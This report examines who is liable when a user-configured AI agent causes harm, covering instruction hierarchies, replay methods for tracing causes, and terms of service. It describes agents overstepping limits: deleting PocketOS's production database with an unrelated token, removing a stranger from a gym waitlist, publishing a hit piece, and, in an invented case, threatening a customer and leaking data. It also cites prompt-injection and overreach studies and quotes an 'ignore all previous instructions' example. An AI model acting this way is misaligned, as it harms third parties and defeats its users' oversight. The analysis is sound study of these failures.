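# Who Answers for a User-Configured AI Agent: Model Provider, Platform or User

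## The model provider, the platform and the user who configures the agent

A user-configured AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools and accounts. The user sets its goals, permissions or persona, but the platform and model belong to someone else. For example, a shopkeeper might use an agent to answer suppliers' emails, or an office manager might use one to book and pay for travel. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text.

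Most such agents involve three parties. The model provider trains the model and usually supplies it through an interface (an API) that other businesses pay to use. The platform is the company whose product hosts the agent. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's own, and supplies the tools and default settings. The user is the person or business that configures the agent and sets it to work. The agent can also affect third parties, who have no contract with the provider or the platform about it.

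The question of who answers for an agent became pressing once models began to act. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, contrasts asking a model for a draft email with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The model writes the email, and the person decides whether to send it. The agent may compare airlines, enter payment details and complete the purchase without a human reviewing the payment.

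### From a setting to an act

A language model cannot send an email by itself. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent as a wrapper of ordinary software that passes messages between a rented model and a set of tools. With the platform's and the user's contributions filled in, the loop runs like this:

1. The user writes a goal and connects accounts, handing over passwords or other credentials.
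2. The agent software assembles a request from the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's instructions and recent events, and sends it to the model provider.
3. The model, which the provider has trained to respect its usage rules, returns text. The text may include a tool instruction, such as an email to send.
4. The agent software carries out the tool instruction or blocks it. If it goes ahead, it uses the user's credentials.
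5. The software adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, and the loop starts again.

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the only information it has about the job is what the software sends. Step 4 matters most for responsibility because it puts a gate between the model's output and the outside world, and someone other than the model provider usually builds that gate. Burgess argues that the agent software determines whether anything comes of the model's reply, however inappropriate the reply is.

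The user sets the agent's goal but seldom decides how the agent pursues it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. An agent can choose its own means, call on other AI systems and change course as information arrives. People buy agents for this autonomy, but it also means that a harmless goal can lead to an act nobody chose.

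### What each party can see, change and stop

The table describes the common case in which provider, platform and user are separate.

| Party | Sees | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The requests and replies that pass through its service, but not what happens afterwards in the user's accounts | Training, usage rules, its own added instructions, the model versions on offer | A single reply, or a customer's access to the model |
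| Platform | Its system prompt, the user's settings and the tool instructions | The prompt, the tools, the defaults, the approval steps, the choice of model | A tool instruction before it runs, or the user's account |
| User | Their own instructions, the agent's replies and its effects on their accounts | The goal, the permissions, the connected accounts | The task, or the agent's access to an account |

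More is hidden from each party than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that users may not know the platform's instructions exist and may have different goals from the platform. OpenAI may insert messages that the platform never sees, and may withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning from the platform. The model also cannot determine from a request whether there is an end user separate from the platform.

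A provider can also change how an agent behaves when nobody has changed its settings. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations moved automatically to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In January, while reducing how long one model reasoned before answering, the company accidentally lowered a second setting and did not restore it until February 4. These changes affected a chat product, but a similar change could explain why a business's agent suddenly behaves differently, and the business could have little means of finding out.

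Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has a complete picture. Providers know how their models typically fail but not how they are used. Platforms adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically able than the provider. Users know their own business best but may not know about the model's known failures. Commercial secrecy keeps the parties from sharing some of what they know. Other risks arise only when different parties' components interact, so there is nothing to share about them until the agent is running.

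### The published ranking of instructions

Since instructions reach the model from several sources, they can conflict. Providers train their models to rank them, and some publish the ranking. OpenAI used five levels in the 2025 Model Spec:

- Root: rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override in a conversation.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
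- Developer: instructions from the customer of the API, which in most products is the platform.
- User: instructions from the end user.
- Guideline: defaults, such as those on style, that context alone can displace.

Material with no authority of its own, including web pages, quoted text and tool results, ranks below all five levels. The labels can be confusing because a platform's system prompt enters at the developer level, while the "system" level belongs to OpenAI. The top level, also OpenAI's, was called "Platform" until September 2025.

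This order lets a platform restrict its users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a platform tells a mathematics tutor to give hints but no solutions. If a pupil tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, it should give another hint. A shop's AI assistant may likewise steer customers away from competitors' goods. But the model should refuse if a library app tells it to reproduce any book in full, because a higher rule protects authors' rights. OpenAI gives platforms wide latitude because it believes those that restrict users too tightly will lose business. The threat of losing business may protect users, who can switch to another product, but it doesn't protect third parties, who never chose the product.

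Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, addresses similar questions in a document it calls a constitution. It names three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and end users. An operator corresponds to a platform. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that other developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

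OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI said that it sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported. Mowshowitz found the ranking essentially unchanged, with two differences that matter for agents. OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information and breaking the law. OpenAI also moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it.

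None of this guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says that Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the same of OpenAI's production models and gives four reasons: training lags behind the text, sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation, and a model may give right answers in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. The Model Spec also covers only the model, while usage policies, monitoring and enforcement are separate layers.

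### Three ways of setting up an agent

The three roles do not always belong to three parties. In the first set-up, the model provider hosts the agent builder, so it is also the platform. It writes the prompt and builds the controls between the model and the outside world. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes such controls in ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A substitute credential keeps the real card details from the agent. These safeguards work even if the model misreads the user's wishes. The user's role can also be split between two people. Someone who builds a custom version of ChatGPT for others can write instructions at developer level, while the person who chats with it can give them only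 at user level.

In the second case, a separate company sells a product that runs on a rented model, so the provider, platform and user are distinct. Reed and colleagues point out that there may be several intermediaries, in sequence or side by side. (They call these companies "deployers", a word the EU's AI Act reserves for the party that uses the system.) The user typically deals only with the platform, which can build its own approval steps if it wants tight control or leave the matter to the model.

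The third set-up has no host. The user downloads open-source agent software, runs it on their own machine and buys a key, a code the model provider uses to grant access to its model and bill for use. Yao describes one such agent, OpenClaw, which wakes on a schedule, keeps its memory between sessions and sends messages on the user's behalf through WhatsApp, Slack and other services. Whoever buys the key is both a "developer" in OpenAI's terms and an end user, so no platform ranks above them. The platform's job is split between the programmers, who wrote the default prompt and the tools but do not operate the running copy, and the user, who can read every instruction and shut the program down. The user therefore has a platform's powers but, in many cases, not its expertise. The provider can still cut off access by disabling the key, unless the user runs an open-weight model, one whose files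 anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

### The invoice case

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A small business tells its agent to collect unpaid invoices and not to stop. The agent runs on a separate company's platform and a rented model, as in the second set-up. The platform's system prompt discourages the agent from asking for confirmation. The model sends threats to one of the business's customers and publishes the customer's private data, causing the customer to lose $40,000. The customer deals with the business but has no contract with the platform or the model provider, and so counts as a third party.

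Nobody told the agent to make a threat. Each instruction is ordinary on its own, since many businesses want persistence and many platforms want fewer interruptions. Together, the instructions removed the points at which a person might have noticed the problem. Reed and colleagues trace this kind of risk to the interaction between components, and neither the business nor the platform could have found it by reading only its own instruction.

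If the model were OpenAI's, two root-level sections of the 2025 Spec would have conflicted with the instructions. One required every grant of autonomy to include a time limit, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new one, and "do not stop" contradicts that. The other told the model to keep side effects small and to ask when in doubt. Since October 2026 the second section has ranked at user level, so a platform can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays the opinion of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes little practical difference given what users could already do. That opinion is about users, whereas in the invoice case the pressure comes from the platform. The change could matter there, although a prompt that only discourages confirmation may not count as an explicit override.

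A model that followed the Spec would have refused both the threats and the publication, whatever the prompt contained, because a platform cannot authorize a model to break root rules against exposing private data or acting unlawfully. The model therefore failed by the provider's own published terms. The customer, however, cannot command the agent and must rely on the model's judgment or on one of the three parties stepping in. An email from the customer demanding that the agent stop would reach the model as tool output, which has no authority as an instruction. OpenAI has clarified that models may sometimes give such material implicit weight, when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The model is also supposed to consider people outside the conversation.

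### Causing harm, deserving blame, being liable and being able to pay

The ranking determines which instruction the model should follow, but not who owes the customer $40,000. The question of who owes the money has four parts that people often treat as one.

Who caused a harm is a question of fact, and several parties can cause the same harm. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, an earlier OpenAI paper, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Several parties, including the model's developer, could have prevented the mistake. In the invoice case, the model's training, the platform's prompt and the business's instruction all contributed. Separating such contributions when investigating real incidents is a problem of evidence.

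Blame is a moral judgment about those causes. Burgess would place most of it on whoever accepts an output and acts on it. On this view, the model provider answers for accepting a prompt, the agent's integrator answers for acting on the reply, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility. This works fairly well for a user who runs open-source software and controls whether an output is acted on. It is much less convincing on a hosted platform, where the business may see neither the system prompt nor the email before it is sent, and cannot refuse an output it never saw. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, reject placing the whole burden on any one party for this reason. They would allocate responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible.

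Liability is a legal conclusion, and it needs a rule that connects a party to the loss. A party can deserve some blame and owe nothing, or owe money without having been careless. The main terms are these:

| Term | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care | The customer argues that a careful platform would have required approval before the agent published anything |
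| Strict liability | Liability for harm that does not depend on proof of carelessness | The customer argues that the agent was a defective product, however careful its makers |
| Vicarious liability | Liability of one party for a wrong done by another who acts for it | The customer argues that the business should answer for its agent as it would for an employee |
| Proximate cause | A link between conduct and harm that is close and foreseeable enough for the law to count | The provider replies that it could not foresee this use |
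| Comparative fault | A rule that divides a loss according to each party's share of fault | A court assigns each party a percentage |
| Joint and several liability | A rule that lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties | The customer collects $40,000 from whichever liable party has the money |
| Contribution | A claim by a party that has paid more than its share against the others who are liable | The party that paid seeks the rest from the other two |
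| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs | The business has promised to repay the platform for claims over the agent |
| Liability cap | A contract term that limits how much one party can recover from another | The platform's terms limit what the business can recover from it |

Proximate cause is particularly hard to establish here. As Yao explains, a provider cannot predict which error a model will make and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take, so each can call the specific harm unforeseeable. Some scholars answer that failures of this general type are foreseeable even when the particular one is not. Yao accepts that this helps show that someone owed a duty of care, but not that it shows how to divide the fault among several parties. In California, AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading, as a defense in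 itself, that the system acted autonomously. The law could apply to a model provider, a platform and a user alike.

The last part is being able to pay, and it can undo the other three. Suppose a court finds all three parties liable for a $40,000 loss and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the business ($20,000), 30 percent to the platform ($12,000) and 20 percent to the provider ($8,000). If the business is bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, the customer recovers $20,000 and bears the other half of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full $40,000 from the provider. The provider can then recover $12,000 from the platform in contribution, but it is unlikely to recover the business's $20,000, which would leave it bearing $28,000 of the loss with 20 percent of the fault.

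## Tracing a harmful act to the model, the system prompt or the user's settings

A court that assigns the business 50 percent of the fault in the invoice case needs evidence of what effect the business's instruction had. The threatening email doesn't provide that evidence, because a bad instruction, a careless platform default or a model that failed to follow its instructions could each have produced the same words. The table lists six common failures, the layer each points to, and the change an investigator could make to test whether that layer was the cause.

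| Failure | How it might look in the invoice case | Points first to | Change to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | The business tells the agent to frighten late payers | User | Remove the instruction |
| Ambiguous instruction | The business writes "do not stop" and means "keep sending reminders" | User, and the model for not asking | Reword the instruction |
| Reckless default | The system prompt discourages confirmation | Platform | Restore the approval step |
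| Excessive permissions | The agent can publish on the business's website, though the job needs only email | Whoever granted the access | Withdraw the access |
| Overstepping model | The agent publishes private data although its instructions forbid it | Model provider | Swap the model |
| Planted text (prompt injection) | An email from an outsider contains hidden instructions to publish the file | The outsider, then the model and the platform | Delete the planted text |

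It is easy to blame the wrong party for an agent's excessive permissions. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an OpenClaw agent access to his iMessage account, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Boyd granted that access himself, but in other cases the platform grants it without the user noticing. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, traces many violations by OpenHands to a file tool that combines reading and writing, so the agent can change files even when its task is only to read them.

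### Replaying the task

The basic test is to run the job again with one thing changed. It takes five steps:

1. Save the record before anyone edits it: the requests to the model, its replies, the tool calls with their times, the model version, and the prompt, persona and permissions as they stood that day.
2. Build a copy of the accounts and websites involved, so that the replays threaten nobody.
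3. Run the original set-up many times and count the harmful runs.
4. Change one layer, leave the rest alone and count again. Then restore it and change the next.
5. Change layers in pairs, since two settings may do damage only together.

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies this method to chatbots. The experiment fed the same 100 scripts of user messages to three models under three personas (default, sarcastic and cold) and collected 90,000 replies. Because the user messages were the same for every persona, differences between personas could be attributed to the system prompt. Agents are harder to replay because a different action changes the agent's next input, and the copied website has to respond to that action as the real one would have.

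Suppose an investigator replays the invoice case 200 times in each of five set-ups and gets these invented results:

| Set-up | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 18% |
| Without the platform's line against confirmation | 8 | 4% |
| Without the business's "do not stop" | 10 | 5% |
| Without either line | 4 | 2% |
| Both lines, different model | 6 | 3% |

Removing the platform's line prevents 14 of every 18 harmful runs, or 78 percent. Removing the business's line prevents 72 percent, and changing the model prevents 83 percent. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not a cause. If none of the three ever prevents harm, they all meet that standard. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most harmful runs needed more than one of the three. They are evidence of causation, but a court cannot convert them directly into shares of fault.

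A single replay of an incident is weak evidence because models choose their words partly at random. If an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, 50 replays will miss the problem about 36 percent of the time, and an investigator needs about 150 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. The provider may also have changed or retired the model since the incident, possibly without announcing it. And if the platform kept the tool calls but discarded the prompts, nobody can rebuild the original set-up.

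Using another AI model to score thousands of replays is risky. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that most judge models did significantly worse than random guessing on examples where the system prompt and the user often conflicted. They tended to prefer replies that followed the user and broke the system prompt. An investigator relying on such a judge could miss the violations a platform wants to prove. Checking replays against fixed rules about what the agent did, such as "published a phone number", is safer but still produces errors.

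An injured person may not need to trace a harmful act all the way to its source to win in court. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. This helps most when one company clearly controlled the system. When the model provider, the platform and the user are all possible defendants, a court may infer that someone was at fault and still not know which of them it was.

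### How much the wording and the platform matter

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which can read files, change them and run commands. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such agents go beyond a harmless request. In one test, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is the only copy of a company's production passwords. The agent should delete the junk and ask about the rest, but an overeager one also deletes the passwords.

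To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated the scope of the user's consent. They ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three models. Without the consent text, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0 to 17.1 percent for GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A user or platform that states the limits can therefore prevent a good deal of harm, though how much is less certain. In a broader set of scenarios that also varied the files, distractions and phrasing, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. For MiniMax, a second batch generated from a different random seed gave 6.6 percent instead of 21.1.

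Next they held the model fixed and changed the platform. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, repeated the comparison with a new set of scenarios and 10,000 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the two experiments gave these rates of overstepping:

| Platform | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 11.0% |
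| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 27.7% | 19.6% |

Both experiments found that the platform matters a great deal, but OpenHands ranked safest in the first and least safe in the second. The first team credited its low rate of overstepping to its habit of asking before it continues. The second team used a stricter scoring rule that counted any net addition or deletion of files as overstepping, even one the user might have welcomed. It also steered its runs toward the scenarios most likely to cause trouble and added text that nudged the agent to overreach. Its rates therefore measure how often a tester can provoke the behavior, and ordinary users would see less of it.

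Across all 20 pairings of platform and model in *SNARE*, the platform accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often agents overstepped, the model for 21 percent and the particular pairing for 23 percent. GLM-5 overstepped in 8 percent of runs in Claude Code and 57.2 percent in OpenHands. A model provider could cite these figures to shift blame to the platform, but they cover one set of products, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since. In a lawsuit, only a rate measured on the exact pairing that caused the harm would be convincing.

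The evidence on user-written personas is thinner, and much of it doesn't measure harm. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a task explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in agents' behavior than the assigned persona did. The personas whose effects carried over from one story to another contained concrete language about actions, such as "prefers conversation". In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers removed the persona file from five Claude Code agents, simplified their system prompt and saw no clear difference in the range of activities they took up. Five agents are too few for a firm conclusion, but an investigator who finds an aggressive persona file should still test its effect on the agent's behavior before treating it as the cause.

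*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested how reliably models follow the published ranking of instructions. It ran 2,688 scenarios on 32 model configurations, five times each. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time on average. When the conflicting instruction was hidden in a tool result, such as an email, they stuck to the user's task only 69.6 percent of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent, so the choice of model matters a lot. Among system-prompt rules, the models were worst at obeying limits on which tools they could use, so a platform that wants to keep an agent away from a tool should remove the tool rather than forbid its use in the system prompt.

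A model can also ignore an instruction because of its position. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models and found that when a message contained two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. Investigators therefore have to keep the instructions in the same order when they run replays, or they may mistake an effect of position for an effect of content.

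### The deleted PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane says it then looked for an access token, a code that lets software log in, and found one in an unrelated file. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, in nine seconds.

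Each party had set something that mattered:

- Anthropic had trained the model.
- Cursor had written the system prompt and advertised guardrails against destructive commands.
- PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but it had also stored a token that could delete production data. Crane says that he created it to manage web domains and did not know how much it could do.
- Railway, an outside site in this case, carried out any deletion that arrived through its programming interface with a valid token, at once and with no undo. Its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action.

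Another customer had lost a volume on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

The two companies' accounts differ on Railway's tokens and on data recovery. Crane writes that the tokens could not be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, having restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data.

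When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, and this "confession" drew much of the attention. The list is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context. It is better evidence of which rules were in that text. One rule prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a Railway volume. The model should have inferred that the rule's purpose covered this case, but the narrow wording may have contributed to the deletion. Crane says that the cited rules are consistent with both Cursor's published prompt and PocketOS's own instructions, so it is not clear who wrote which rules.

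Neither account describes a replay or specifies whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Without this information, nobody can say how often the same model would do this, or whether a different one would have stopped. The effect of the permissions is much easier to assess. A token limited to web domains could not have deleted the volume, whatever the model did, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway has since added that delay, so the deletion would now be reversible in a replay against its live service.

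US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has argued that when companies claimed an AI system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa (2026) reports the remark in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* and points out that it does not describe the PocketOS case well, because the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

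### The gym waitlist

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. The agent found it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed a stranger from first place on a waitlist where Andrew was fourth. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software checked whose account was making a reservation or joining a waitlist, but didn't check who owned a booking before cancelling it. Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the software did check accounts when adding someone to a waitlist.

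Which layer failed depends partly on the order of events, and the accounts conflict. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place when Andrew asked whether it could move him to the top. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts Andrew's request first. If the agent acted unprompted, the model overstepped. If Andrew asked first, his instruction was at least ambiguous. The security researcher Florian Roth has argued that Andrew was asking for something no legitimate feature could do. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), leans toward the version in which Andrew asked first, describing the removal as achieving the requested task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. A timestamped log of the cancellations and messages would settle the order.

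OpenClaw's instructions may have contributed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default persona file, which instructs the agent to be resourceful before asking and to be careful with external actions, such as emails, tweets and "anything public". Cancelling a gym booking is an external action, but it doesn't resemble any of those examples. The Next Web's account does not include Andrew's persona file, so it is unclear whether he had changed the default.

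The identity of the model behind the agent is uncertain. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, says it was Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age (*AI agent hacks gym to book workout*) that the exact model had not been specified and that the latest models from top companies would usually refuse. Some readers doubted the whole story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. Much of the published evidence is the agent's own messages, and the booking company declined to discuss security matters.

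A provider or platform would struggle to argue that this kind of failure was unforeseeable, because a well-known security expert had been warning audiences about it. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

### The blog post about a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from MJ Rathbun, an account run by an OpenClaw agent. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) noted on February 12. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's statement and the agent's persona file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog).

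In this case the user had a lot of control over the agent but used little of it. The user told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The persona file described the agent as a programming "God" and contained an instruction not to back down when it was right. The file lacked OpenClaw's default advice to be careful with external actions, but it did contain instructions not to be abusive or leak private information.

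It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own persona file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. If the agent added that line, the "user setting" was an earlier output of the model, and the operator failed to supervise it. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted on its own at 75 percent, with 20 percent for an operator who directed or approved the attack and 5 percent for a human posing as an AI. He bases the first figure partly on GitHub records, described in an earlier post on The Shamblog, that show the agent active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared 8 hours into that period. Software was therefore probably doing the work, but an operator could still have told it to retaliate.

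An investigator could answer most of these questions from the operator's messages and the persona file's edit history. Replaying the incident would also require knowing which model wrote the post. The operator had rotated among models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

### When one agent delegates to another

Tracing a harmful act gets harder when an agent hands part of its job to another company's agent. Suppose the business's agent in the invoice case asks a second company's agent to locate a debtor, gets back a home address and publishes it. The second company can say it answered a lawful request, and the first platform can say the address came from elsewhere. Each has only its own part of the record. The ranking of instructions doesn't help an investigator here, because the first agent's request may reach the second as a user's instruction,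 while the reply comes back as a tool result with no authority.

Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog that liability rules still rest on the assumption that a person chose a particular AI system and that the injured party can identify its developer. When one AI agent picks another while running, no human has chosen the combination. California's AB 316 would stop the company behind each agent from pleading that its AI acted autonomously, but it gives no guidance on how to divide the loss between the companies.

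A second agent also multiplies the number of replays needed. Testing two versions each of the model, the system prompt and the user's settings takes 8 set-ups for one agent and 64 for two. At 200 runs per set-up, two agents require 12,800 runs, and both companies would have to cooperate and still have the versions they used at the time.

Srinivasan would require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The log would need verifiable agent identifiers to connect each entry to a responsible company. If the trace still fails, one option she raises is to presume that the delegating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would spare the injured person from reconstructing the chain and give that developer a strong reason to keep the logs. It could also make the developer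 pay for the mistakes of an agent that nobody at the company chose.

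## What terms of service make each party promise and pay

Users usually agree to answer for an agent before it has done anything, by accepting the terms of service, the standard contract for opening an account. This agreement applies whether an investigator later traces any harm to the model, the system prompt or the user's settings.

### Which contract applies

In early December 2026, US users came under these contracts:

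- OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, took effect on January 1. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, add rules for particular features and prevail if the documents conflict. Businesses have a separate agreement, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* summarizes. ConductAtlas is a website that uses software to track changes in companies' terms.
- Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on October 8, 2025. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for businesses and developers, date from June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.
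- Google (2026) brought its current general terms into effect on July 30. Its office suite, Google Workspace, has come under the separate Google Cloud terms since October 2025, as Google Cloud (2026) notes.
- Anysphere makes the coding agent Cursor. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, for individuals, carry the date September 3, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Businesses sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. Cursor is now called Grok Build, and the business agreement names SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, as an affiliate. Cursor is therefore no longer independent of every model provider, though it still uses other companies' models.
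- Agent Machines' *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on May 8. Agent Machines is a small open-source system for running agents. Its code comes under the MIT license, a short standard text that many open-source projects use.

A user's contract depends more on the plan they buy than on what they do with it. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, even when the user runs its agents Claude Code and Cowork. API access falls under the commercial terms. In February 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of consumer logins with outside agents such as OpenClaw and urged users to switch to API keys, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. Anyone who switched also moved to the commercial terms.

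### Who answers for the agent and who must watch it

OpenAI now has a clause for people who use its autonomous agents, which it calls "dots". ConductAtlas recorded the new duties on September 30, 2026. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which OpenAI says includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. If the agent buys things, the user must monitor the accounts it pays from and report errors to the bank or payment company.

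Anthropic makes consumers responsible for "all Actions", its term for what the service does on a user's behalf. According to its help page *Using Cowork safely*, this includes messages sent, content published, purchases, and data accessed or modified. The first two describe the harm in the invoice case almost exactly.

Cursor can run code without asking first, and Anysphere's terms make anyone who turns this feature on "solely responsible" for the results, including lost data. It is unknown whether PocketOS had the feature on, but even with it off, the company would have had a weak claim. According to Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, users have borne all risks of using Cursor's suggestions since June 2025. The current business agreement also excludes liability for lost data and requires customers to keep their own backups.

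| Contract | Who answers for the agent's acts | Who must supervise, and how | What the company disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | User | User: set limits, review actions, monitor accounts | All warranties |
| OpenAI, business | Customer, under the same agent clause | Customer, in the same way | All warranties on test versions of features |
| Anthropic, consumer | User | User: confirm accuracy before relying on an action | All warranties, and any assurance that actions will go as intended |
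| Anthropic, commercial | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer: decide when a human should review, and warn its own users about errors | All warranties except a few formal ones |
| Google, general | User, for what they do with their account | No duty specific to agents | All warranties, unless a particular service's terms grant one |
| Anysphere, individual | User, and solely the user for code that runs automatically | User: safeguards, testing and monitoring | All warranties |
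| Anysphere, business | Customer, on the same terms | Customer, in the same way | All warranties, except that the product will largely match its documentation and that Anysphere will make reasonable efforts against malware |
| MIT license | Not covered | Not covered | All warranties and all liability |

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* refer business customers to a section on "Agentic AI Services".

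Smaller platforms follow the same pattern. Cortex, which hosts business agents on other companies' models, makes customers solely responsible for their agents' system prompts, personas, messages and commitments. Outside services have begun to add similar clauses. The web-hosting company Vercel now counts connected third-party tools as "Authorized Users" of its marketplace, so their actions bind the customer, according to Host Hunters' *Updates to legal terms*.

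The duty to supervise is hard to carry out when an agent works unattended. Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. A user can do this with a draft, but checking an email after the agent has sent it is too late to prevent any harm. The user could require approval for every email, but would then lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

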